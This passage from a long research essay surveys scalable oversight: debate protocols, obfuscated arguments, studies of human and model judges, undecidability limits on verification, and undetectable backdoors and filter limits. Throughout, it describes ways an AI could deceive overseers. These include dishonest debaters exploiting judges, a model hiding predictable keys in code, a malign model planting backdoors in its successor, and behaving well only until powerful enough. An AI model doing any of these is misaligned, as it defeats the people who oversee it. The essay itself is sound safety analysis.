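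They also say their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, needs testing. In their first experiment, the judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of digits correctly when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. But neither debater could lie about a pixel's colour, so the evidence the judge saw was always accurate.

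### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests from 2020 in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules in response. Some debaters gave ambiguous answers and later picked whichever meaning suited them. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later question a copy that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. Debaters could also gain by overstating probabilities. If the honest answer is 98%, a debater who claims 99.99% will look better 98% of the time, so the rules had to score the accuracy of the stated probabilities instead of counting wins.

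They found no remedy for the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false claim whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to be composite although nobody is known to have found its factors. The honest debater runs a test that shows it is composite and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues as follows:

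1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. Therefore it has none.

At least one of the first two claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably tell which without factoring the number. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because any small range almost certainly contains no factor. The dishonest debater can likewise complain that the honest proof contains a mistake somewhere.

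Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat a debate, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They had more trouble with the physics questions, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every problem they studied. To build one, a debater chooses a plausible subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then argues from that subclaim and repeats the process. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

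Honest arguments can look much the same. The researchers mapped two, and less than half of each already contained around 30 points. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single point to favour the right side.

Some arithmetic shows how little a judge can do. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw. Checking a random step finds the flaw 0.1% of the time, and for a 95% chance of finding it the judge must check 950 steps. The judge could instead estimate how reliable each step looks, but if the conclusion needs every step and their errors are independent, tiny differences decide the verdict:

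| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all 1,000 are right |
|---|---|
| 99.99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.8% | 14% |

Few people could tell a step that is 99.99% likely to be correct from one that is 99.8% likely, yet that difference is enough to make an argument bad even though it looks sound.

An argument that fails only if it has many flaws is much easier to check. If overturning the conclusion takes 100 bad steps out of 1,000, checking 29 steps at random gives a 95% chance of finding a bad one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only arguments that are this robust or small enough to search. They think many important decisions rest on neither kind of argument. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of something from long experience but unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

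### Writing out every step

A debater can't hide a flaw in an unexplored branch if the argument has no unexplored branches. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, build a protocol on this idea. In its simplest form:

1. A carries out the task and writes down every step. Wherever the task calls for human judgment, A predicts what a person would say.
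2. B points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. A verifier checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

If a task takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Winning therefore takes more steps than the task itself by a factor of roughly log T, which is about 20 for a million steps. The number of human judgments stays constant as T grows.

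People don't always agree, so a second version treats their answers as random. In one example, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude studies with clear flaws. A predicts that 75% of raters would find a flaw in one study. If B disputes this, the verifier asks raters, and A wins if the share who find one is close enough to 75%.

This version also stops A from choosing convenient random numbers. Each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they use the fractional part of the sum. As long as one of the two numbers is random, so is the result. The company could choose the constant in its key generator this way, so that no single model could pick the constant by working backwards from a secret.

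But small errors in many predictions can add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore requires the task M to be K-Lipschitz: for any two sets of human answer probabilities O and O′,

$$\sup_x\big|P[M^{O}(x)=1]-P[M^{O'}(x)=1]\big| < K\,\sup_z\big|P[O(z)=1]-P[O'(z)=1]\big|$$

If each answer's probability changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result changes by less than K points. Both the honest debater's work and the number of human judgments grow with K². A task that fails if any one of 1,000 judgments goes the other way can have K near 1,000, and would then need about a million times as much of both as a task with K = 1. Even at K = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million human answers to the disputed question, because the proof requires only that this number stay fixed as T grows, not that it be practical.

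The protocol also assumes that the debaters predict human judgments accurately and that a full explanation exists that people could check given enough time. That explanation may be far too long to write. A companion essay, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, considers an AI that solves problems with shortcuts learned in training. If its solution has 1,000 steps, and justifying each step to a person takes another 1,000, the full transcript has a million steps. The debaters would need to write only 2,000 if B picked one of the AI's steps and A expanded only that one.

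But B would then have to know which shortcut was wrong, so the problem of obfuscated arguments returns. The essay proposes that B test A on similar problems in which B has secretly planted solutions. If A can't solve them, the judge has reason to doubt that A can solve its own problem. The essay gives cases where this works and others where it fails.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the opponent has to do. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim, such as that a code change is safe, into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw. Alice must show that his estimates are wrong.

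1. Bob gives the probability p that Alice's claim is true.
2. Alice says whether p is too low, about right or too high, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether Alice's claim would follow. Alice gains if the result differs from p in the direction she named and loses if it differs in the other.
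5. Alice picks a subclaim. It becomes the new claim, Bob's probability for it becomes the new p, and they return to step 2.
6. In the last round, a person judges the claim directly, and that verdict replaces the random draw.

In round k, Alice's reward is

$$r_k=\rho^{-k}\,s_k\,(z_k-p_k)$$

and Bob's is the negative of hers. Here s is 1 if Alice called the estimate too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it, while z is 1 if the claim came out true and 0 if not. Rounds count down from d to 0, so the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each time. An honest Alice may lose a little in early rounds while Bob tells a consistent false story, but she recovers it when he contradicts himself or meets the human verdict. She also gets a small initial reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) if a draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer.

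The false argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw that nobody can find. Its steps are divided into ten large groups, each containing ten small groups of ten steps. Bob says that the whole argument is wrong, but that each large group is 90% likely to be right, each small group 99% and each step 99.9%. Alice picks a step and says his estimate is too low. In 999 cases out of 1,000 she gains 0.001, and in the remaining case she loses 0.999, so on average she gains nothing, and Bob has defeated the argument without knowing where the flaw is.

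But he could give the same estimates for a correct argument with the same structure, and an honest Alice would gain 0.001 every time. The two arguments produce identical results until somebody happens to pick the flawed step, so telling them apart would take hundreds or thousands of debates.

### Stability and the theorem

The protocol guarantees that an honest prover wins only if her argument is stable. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, and z′ a random set of answers in which each has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If M works out the main claim from those answers, the argument is ρ-stable at that point when, for every ε and every such z′,

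$$P\big[M(z')\ne M(z)\big]\le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims isn't very stable. If one subclaim, chosen at random, is made wrong, each has only a 10% chance of error, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ must be at least 10. The claim that most studies find a drug effective is more stable when 400 out of 600 do, even though it rests on hundreds of pieces of evidence. To remove the majority, 100 of those 400 studies would have to be reversed. If the 100 are chosen at random, each of the 400 has a 25% chance of reversal, which gives a ρ of 4.

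An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version instead uses each subclaim's own probability of being wrong.

The corrected theorem has two halves. The first says that if Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can earn an expected payoff of at least

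$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

on nearly every question, whatever Bob does. The second says that for any strategy Alice might use, some Bob of limited size holds her average payoff to at most

$$\frac{P[\text{Alice is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta$$

where η is a small allowance that shrinks as Bob does more work. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, an honest Alice earns at least 0.0625. An Alice who is right on 80% of questions earns at most 0.05 plus η, so a training process that maximises her reward should make her more accurate.

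A second theorem applies if training reaches an approximate equilibrium, in which Bob has adapted to Alice and she can't do much better. If stability and answerability each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, Alice will be right on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of all questions. With ε at 1% and the same ρ and d, she would be right on more than 95% of questions if each condition failed on no more than about 0.06% of them.

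The second half of the first theorem doesn't require stability. Alice can't profit from an unstable argument, whether she is honest or dishonest, because the protocol can't tell the two apart. If no stable argument exists, her payoff falls below the known threshold and the company should treat the question as unanswered. The company loses some true answers this way, but otherwise it would accept false ones that look the same. For the payments company, the loss could be large. An argument that a key generator is secure usually fails if any part of it fails, so it is more like the ten subclaims than the 600 studies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove the mathematical parts of an argument in a form that a computer can check, and debate only the parts that depend on uncertain evidence.

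The theorem is also limited as a recipe for training. The bound on Bob's size contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims but over a billion for ten, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. And the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him needs the correct answers at every step. The company doesn't have them, so it would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator about as good.

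### When the human judgment is wrong

These theorems model human judgment as an oracle, a source of answers that the proof takes as given. The correct answer to a question is whatever follows from the oracle's answers. If the engineers always judge that a fixed number in a key generator is harmless, then "harmless" is the correct answer under the theorem. An honest debater has to give that answer, and Bob would lose if he pointed out the danger.

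An opponent can sometimes avoid the engineers' blind spot by leading the debate to something the engineers judge well, such as a correct prediction of the next ten keys. This works only if the debate contains such a step and somebody can find it. Random disagreement among raters is less of a problem, since the 2023 protocol allows for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate could work with an oracle that is wrong on some set of questions.

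The later paper on prover-estimator debate also does not solve the problem of systematic human error, and debaters might still hide information in their subclaims. The fixed number in the key generator would be a good place to hide it. The paper's guarantee also holds only on average, so the 5% of questions that Alice may get wrong could include every question about predictable keys. A safety case built on debate therefore needs further assumptions about the judges and the training.

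Removing the opponent wouldn't remove the reliance on human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single AI proves its claims to an efficient verifier, and these also use human judgment as an oracle.

### How well people and models judge debates

Irving and colleagues worried that people might accept an argument because they already believed its conclusion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants judged questions about scientific and technological developments that most people don't know well, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated opposing answers in three short turns each. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which might be wrong. Other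 language models also served as judges.

| Judge and procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate helped people, but they were still wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The debate group started with lower accuracy than the consultancy group, so part of its gain may be regression to the mean. People who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the judges in that analysis. The voting result comes from a reanalysis of the same participants' answers. Letting people discuss the debate with one another produced no measurable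 improvement.

Among the AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be chance, but Gemma's was too large to be. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or false belief and put them on panels. When copies of one model discussed a debate, judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and they abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Panels of different models did better, as expected if copies share blind spots.

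Rhetorical tricks can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single trick had a clear effect.

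This experiment may overstate the problem. The researchers kept only tricks that had already changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick, which is what debate is supposed to encourage. But models that train against human judges for a long time could discover better tricks than these.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference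 in the other two.

In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Because there were only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat these differences as a hypothesis about why some succeeded. If it is right, adding a critic won't help with predictable keys unless the critic can recognise them.

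In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so almost all of the benefit came from a single independent critique. The method therefore needs less computation, but the experiment provides little evidence about the protocols in the theorems, which depend on many rounds to narrow a dispute to one step.

Training AIs through debate puts more pressure on a judge than a single debate does. Carro and colleagues describe two recent studies of such training. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that it reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Wells and colleagues (2026) used it to improve accuracy on mathematical problems, but their debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

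### Questioning one model

Most people who use an AI have no second model arguing against it. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask when a person can safely accept a claim after questioning a single model. They adapt the interactive proof, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier who chooses what to check. The person, as verifier, accepts the claim once enough checks pass and rejects it as soon as one fails or time runs out. Unlike the debate theorems, their analysis allows the person to make mistakes when checking.

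A passed check counts as evidence only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing it, however cleverly the model answered. Suppose a model claims that a large table of numbers C is the product of two others, A and B. Multiplying them again would be laborious. Instead, a person can choose a random column v of zeros and ones and see whether

$$A(Bv)=Cv$$

If C is wrong, this check exposes it at least half the time. After five independent checks, a wrong table has at most a 3.1% chance of passing them all, assuming the reviewer makes no mistake in its favour. If a correct table has a 99% chance of passing each check, it passes all five about 95% of the time. With ten checks, the figures are 0.1% and 90%. Adding checks therefore catches more wrong tables, but it also rejects more correct ones, and a tired reviewer makes more mistakes.

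Zhang and colleagues prove bounds of this kind even when the person chooses later questions based on earlier answers. They have not yet run tests with people. In simulations where a second language model acted as the verifier, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models and tasks but not for others.

Someone must also supply their method with the probability that a false claim passes a check. If a conference schedule must satisfy 1,000 requirements and breaks one, checking one requirement at random finds the conflict 0.1% of the time, as with the flawed step in an obfuscated argument. For predictable keys, the probability that the engineers' checks expose the flaw is unknown.

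## Do undecidability and cryptography rule such guarantees out?

The payments company still has no check it can trust to expose predictable keys. A theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 shows that no program can correctly report, for every piece of code, whether that code produces predictable keys.

Rice's theorem applies to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether that program has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, which a simple tool can check.

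The proof starts from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program eventually stops on that input. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Now suppose the company had a perfect checker for predictable keys. Given any program M and any input w, an engineer could write a wrapper with two instructions:

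1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
2. If M stops, issue a predictable key.

The wrapper is unsafe exactly when M stops on w, so a perfect checker would solve the halting problem and therefore can't exist. The same argument works with any other harmful behaviour in the second instruction.

### From programs to AI

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has done much of the work of applying such results to AI. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) catalogue more than 40 claimed limits and derive two of them from Rice's theorem. The first, uncontainability, is that nobody can reliably recognise in advance that a superintelligent AI intends harm, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary complex program is harmful. The second, unverifiability, is a general limit on checking proofs, software and intelligent agents. They conclude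 that such results rule out 100% guarantees of security.

*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) relies mainly on a different argument. Anyone who checks a proof may make a mistake, so someone has to check the checker, and so on without end. More checking makes an error less likely but never impossible. This is equally true of every theorem in mathematics, and Yampolskiy admits that his own argument is only probably correct. If the company could become as sure of its key generator as mathematicians are of a well-known theorem, it would have all the assurance it needs.

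Yampolskiy's later claim of unmonitorability doesn't rest on Rice's theorem either. In *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argues that nobody can monitor an advanced AI well enough to predict all its capabilities before they appear. Many of his arguments concern the limits of human monitors.

### Infallible, complete and tractable

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes a more ambitious case from Rice's theorem. He argues that no verifier of a general AI can have all three of these properties:

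- It is infallible, or sound: it never accepts an unsafe system.
- It is complete: it accepts every safe system.
- It is tractable: it runs in polynomial time.

Let P be the set of safe programs and V the verifier. Then the first two properties are

$$\text{sound: } V(x)=\text{accept}\Rightarrow x\in P \qquad\quad \text{complete: } x\in P\Rightarrow V(x)=\text{accept}$$

Rice's theorem rules out a verifier with both properties for programs with unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory. A program running on one has finitely many possible states, so a verifier could in principle check them all. In 2025, Melo and colleagues proposed avoiding undecidability in a similar way, by building AI only from programs that are certain to stop.

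Gumbau Mezquita's first answer is that trying everything takes too long. Chess is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions. A key generator that takes a 64-bit seed has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them every second would take about 580 years. The second answer uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. Although a verifier might certify one finite machine, none can settle every such question for all finite machines at once.

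The second answer matters less than the first, because the company needs a guarantee only for the machines in its data centre. The first answer depends on the widely believed but unproven assumption that P ≠ PSPACE, which means that polynomial time isn't enough for every problem in PSPACE. This assumption rules out only polynomial-time verifiers, not every verifier faster than exponential time, as Gumbau Mezquita says. He also asserts without proof that safety specifications for AI need a logic expressive enough to include the hard cases. Because the result concerns the worst case, it shows only that some specifications are intractable, and the company's might not be one of them.

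### Systems that modify themselves

The paper's other main claim is that no algorithm can tell whether a safe system will still be safe after it rewrites itself. This would be very bad news for Christiano's loop, where each round has to preserve the guarantee from the round before. Let Φ be the rule that turns program x into its next version, Φ(x). Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide which programs belong to the set

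$$\{x : x\in P \iff \Phi(x)\in P\}$$

These are the programs whose safety status stays the same. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of having an unchanged status. If Φ depends only on what a program does, so does this property, and the other conditions ensure that some programs have it and others don't. One condition is that a program that never produces any output must count as unsafe, which is odd for a theorem about safety. The proof would work without this condition as long as some programs kept their status and others didn't.

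According to a corollary in the paper, no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even when an overseer knows the current one is. The paper's own example contradicts this. There, "safe" means giving an answer to every input, and the self-modification deletes every answer except the one for input 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so an overseer who knows the current version is safe also knows the next one won't be. The undecidable question is whether the current version is safe.

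Other rules do support the corollary. Suppose the current version's answer to input 0 is the name of a program M, and the next version answers input y only if M is still running after y steps. The next version then answers every input only if M never stops, so predicting its safety means solving the halting problem. Self-modification therefore makes safety impossible to predict under some rules, but not all.

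Gumbau Mezquita goes further and concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing. But the lack of a method that works for every system doesn't rule out a proof about one system. The company could let its model rewrite everything except a locked component that makes the keys, and have its servers refuse keys from anywhere else. The engineers could then prove that every version gets its keys from that component, even if the rest of the software changed every day. Later in the paper, he accepts that restricting the permitted changes avoids the theorem, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement.

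He also uses the theorem to argue against scalable oversight, naming debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling. He says that a supervisor weaker than the AI has blind spots, and that one strong enough to have none is itself a general AI that needs its own supervisor, and so on forever.

His proof about weak supervisors covers those that see the AI's behaviour on only finitely many inputs, and it is a version of the indistinguishability argument. But a verifier can also read code. If a program doubles whatever whole number it receives, a reader can be certain, without running it, that the result is even for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. His proof about strong supervisors assumes that they keep rewriting themselves, but the company could prevent its supervisor from doing so. A verifier also doesn't have to be as clever as the system it checks, because a short program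 can check a proof that it could never have found.

### Rejecting whatever lacks a proof

The main reply to all these arguments is to give up completeness. Rice's theorem concerns verifiers that must classify every program correctly. A verifier that is allowed to reject safe programs can be sound, run fast, and always reach a verdict. A verifier that rejects every program meets this description, but useful ones exist too.

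Programmers use type checkers every day. A type checker examines a program before it runs and, if the checker is sound, accepts the program only when every operation is certain to receive the right kind of data. Suppose a program does a long calculation, picks the number 5 if the result is even and the word "five" if it is odd, and then adds 1. If the result is always even, the addition always works. The type checker still rejects the program because it doesn't carry out the calculation, and the programmer has to rewrite it.

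The payments company could give keys their own type, which only the outside experts' generator can produce. The checker would then reject any program that used something else as a key, whether the model had picked its fixed number at random or worked backwards from a secret, so nobody would have to tell the two cases apart.

Proof-carrying code is more flexible. The model attaches to each program a proof that the program obeys a stated rule, and a small checker confirms that each line of the proof follows from earlier ones. The model does the hard work of finding the proof. The company needn't trust the model, because any proof of a false claim would contain an invalid step, which the checker would find.

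Gumbau Mezquita reasonably describes proof-carrying code as a sacrifice that developers may have to make. But he claims that verifiers that reject correct evidence provide no grounds for trust. His argument has a gap because it treats a system that behaved correctly on every input the verifier saw as "a genuinely safe system", although it might misbehave on the next input. Even when a verifier rejects safe systems, its acceptances can still be perfectly reliable.

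### The price of a proof

The most obvious drawback is lost work. Suppose 9,900 of the model's 10,000 changes in a year are sound and the verifier can accept only 60% of those. The engineers then have to rewrite or abandon 3,960 good changes. Proofs can also be enormous. Yampolskiy mentions one from 2016 that took up 200 terabytes. He also quotes Seshia and colleagues, who study AI verification, as saying that a verifier allowing for everything the environment might do may raise too many false alarms to be useful in practice.

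The checker itself might contain a mistake, and it can't rule this out by certifying itself. Brcic and Yampolskiy explain the reason informally using Löb's theorem, by which a consistent formal system can't in general prove its own soundness. The company has to trust the checker for other reasons, such as that it is short and many people have read it.

A harder problem is deciding what to prove. A computer can check that all keys come from the approved generator, but nobody knows how to turn "no harmful behaviour" into a rule it can check. Brcic and Yampolskiy define safety as staying within a desired set of states of the universe, but nobody can write that set down.

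One reason is that harm depends on the world outside the program. Copying a file of keys to a backup server may be good practice, while copying it to a thief's server is a disaster, and the two programs might differ only in an address. A formal proof needs a formal description of the program's environment, and Seshia and colleagues warn that it may be impossible even to identify which features to include.

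Another reason is that people can only write rules against harms they have thought of. A model that must use the approved generator could still leak good keys through an error message. If the company forbade that too, the model might leak them through the timing of its replies. Each rule blocks one method, even if reviewers could never have spotted its use in a particular program, but somebody must first know that the method exists.

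These methods are also better suited to the code a model writes than to the model itself. A programmer can design software to make its properties easy to prove. Training produces billions of numbers with no such design, and a statement like "this network will never try to mislead its overseer" doesn't yet have a precise meaning in terms of those numbers.

### Monitors that aren't human

Some of the arguments for unmonitorability fail because they assume a human monitor. Yampolskiy observes that people react far more slowly than computers, may die before a very long process ends, and can't follow what happens inside a system with billions of parameters. An AI monitor doesn't have the first two problems and may have less trouble with the third. Yampolskiy says his conclusion holds for any kind of monitor, but human reaction times aren't evidence for that.

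Other arguments apply to any monitor, however fast. An AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. Yampolskiy quotes a comparison with Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during tests. A faster inspector running the same tests would also have been fooled. Rice's theorem also applies to every monitor that is a computer program.

His argument from computational irreducibility falls in between. Computational irreducibility is Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to learn how some processes end is to run every step. A person can't do that for a large model, but an AI monitor could run a copy and watch.

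Yampolskiy also sets a very demanding target. He wants monitors to predict capabilities before they emerge, and he says emergent properties are by definition undetectable in advance. The payments company doesn't need to predict what its model will write, because its reviewers see every change before it goes live. AI reviewers would make the review much faster and cheaper, though they might share the engineers' blind spot.

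### What cryptography can hide

Under Rice's theorem, the programs that defeat a good verifier could still be rare oddities. A result from cryptography is more worrying because it applies to models of realistic size and inspectors with realistic computing power.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir consider a customer who pays someone to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A dishonest trainer can deliver a classifier that seems normal but contains a backdoor. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can change the classifier's answer by slightly changing an input.

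The theorem comes in two strengths, both of which Yampolskiy uses in his case for unmonitorability. In the weaker version, an inspector who can only run the model has no feasible way to find an input on which it differs from an honestly trained one. In the stronger version, the inspector can read everything in the model and still can't tell that it has a backdoor. For every efficient inspector D,

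$$\big|P[D(\text{honest model})=1]-P[D(\text{backdoored model})=1]\big|\le \varepsilon(n)$$

Here D = 1 means that the inspector raises the alarm, and n is a security setting that the trainer chooses. As n grows, ε(n) shrinks faster than 1/nᵏ for any fixed k. So when n is large, an inspector that raises the alarm on 90% of backdoored models must also raise it on almost exactly 90% of honest ones. Unlike in the original indistinguishability argument, the inspector may have the evidence that would separate the two models, but can't extract it in any feasible amount of time.

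The theorem assumes that certain mathematical problems are infeasible to solve, as most modern encryption does. Its stronger version covers particular simple training methods, not the large language models that companies use today. The customer can still reject every model from a trainer they don't trust, which is again sound but incomplete verification. The theorem also concerns detecting hidden behaviour, and it may be possible to remove that behaviour without detecting it.

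Instead of inspecting the model, the company might filter the requests sent to it, using a smaller program that uses less computing power to block the dangerous ones. Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) found limits to this approach in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Under cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which an attacker can easily disguise harmful requests as harmless ones, and no filter with much less computing power than the model can tell them apart. Only the model has enough computing power to understand the disguised request. Filtering a model's outputs is also infeasible in some settings. They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe.

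The company need not accept that conclusion for every model, since the theorem shows only that some models defeat such filters. A filter as powerful as the model could avoid this limit, but it would need about as much compute to run, and the company would then have to decide whether to trust the filter.

### Could ordinary training do the same?

Both cryptographic results involve a deliberate attacker. Neither establishes whether ordinary training, with no hostile trainer, could produce a model whose hidden behaviour is undetectable in this strong sense.

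There is some reason to doubt that training would produce a cryptographically hidden backdoor. Training usually changes a model in many small steps that improve its score. Cryptographic hiding tends to work completely or not at all, so a partly formed version would not improve the score, and training would have no gradual path towards a complete one. If a backdoor did appear by accident, it would do no harm, because only one input in 10⁷⁷ could trigger it and nobody would know which.

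But the inspectors that a company actually has can miss failures even when no cryptography hides them. Wen and colleagues' probe failed to recognise flaws that ordinary training had produced.

A malign model could also be the hostile trainer. Yampolskiy notes that the attacker in the 2022 paper can succeed by controlling only the random choices, even when the training method and data are prescribed. In Christiano's loop, a malign A[4] with this much influence over A[5]'s training might be able to plant a backdoor that no later inspector could find. The company can reduce this risk by drawing the random numbers itself. A model can more easily hide a secret in the code it writes, as the predictable key generator shows, and then its own weights needn't contain a backdoor.

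The results in this debate differ a good deal in their scope:

| Result | What it covers | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | All programs, and any behaviour that some have and others lack | Unlimited memory | Verifiers that reject some safe programs; proofs about particular programs |
| No verifier is infallible, complete and tractable | The hardest specifications for one finite machine; all finite machines together | P ≠ PSPACE for one machine; that AI safety needs a very expressive logic | Verifiers with two of the three properties; easier specifications |
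| Undecidability under self-modification | All programs under one rule of self-modification | The rule makes some safe programs unsafe; a program with no output counts as unsafe | Rules that preserve safety; cases where the current version is known to be safe |
| Regress of verifiers | Every checker, human or machine | Any checker can make a mistake | Very high confidence short of certainty |
| Unmonitorability | Every monitor of an advanced AI | Human limits, in many of the arguments | Checking work after the model produces it and before anyone uses it |
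| Undetectable backdoors | Some models, and every efficient inspector | Some mathematical problems are infeasible; a dishonest trainer | Ordinary training; refusing untrusted models; removal without detection |
| Limits of weaker filters | Some models, and every filter with much less computing power | Some mathematical problems are infeasible; an attacker who writes the requests | Filters as powerful as the model; methods that work inside the model |

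## Can failures be removed or bounded without being found?

Under the 2022 theorem on undetectable backdoors, no inspector can feasibly find certain hidden behaviour in a model. The payments company might still be able to remove such behaviour or work out how often it would occur. But adversarial training, the best-known way of removing rare failures, doesn't help, because developers have to find a failure before they can train it away.

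### Training on the failures that testers find

In adversarial training, an adversary (a person, a program or another AI) searches for inputs on which the model fails, and developers then train the model on those inputs. Ziegler and colleagues proposed this method for high-stakes work, where a single failure could be catastrophic. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler treats avoiding catastrophes as a separate problem from oversight.

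Christiano illustrates the weakness of this method by supposing that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The tenth failure then takes 17 minutes, the twentieth takes 12 days and the thirtieth takes 34 years. A thousand times as many testers could find only about ten more failures in the same time. The world outside the company is far more complex than its tests, so real use will turn up failures that the testers miss.

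Ziegler and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research tried the method in 2022 on language models much weaker than today's. One model suggested ways to continue a piece of text, and a classifier had to filter out any continuation in which someone got injured. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier let through, and the researchers trained it on the examples the contractors found. Before this training, a contractor needed about 20 minutes to find a failure, or 13 minutes with a software search tool. Afterwards it took 44 minutes, or 26 with the tool. The classifier did as well as before on ordinary text.

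Doubling the search time was an improvement, but it is only a single step on Christiano's scale. The contractors could also recognise an injury when they read about one, but adversarial training does not address failures that reviewers would approve if they saw them, such as predictable keys.

Developers could make the search for failures easier by letting the adversary look inside the model. Christiano warns that repeated training on what the adversary finds may remove the failures people can understand and leave the rest. If such a search found a potential catastrophe, he would usually treat it as a near miss and rethink the project instead of training the problem away.

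### Searching for descriptions of bad situations

Testers cannot create the conditions that trigger some failures. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay from research at OpenAI that Christiano mentored, describes a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, the large number from the debate experiments. No tester can write that input, because nobody is known to have found the factors, but somebody may publish them while the model is in use. A model could also start misbehaving on a date later than any in its training data.

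Christiano's proposal is to relax the adversary's task. It no longer has to produce a bad input, only a description of one, which the essay calls a pseudo-input. "A request that contains the factors of RSA-2048" would be enough. The overseer then judges how the model would behave if such a request arrived. Christiano sets two conditions:

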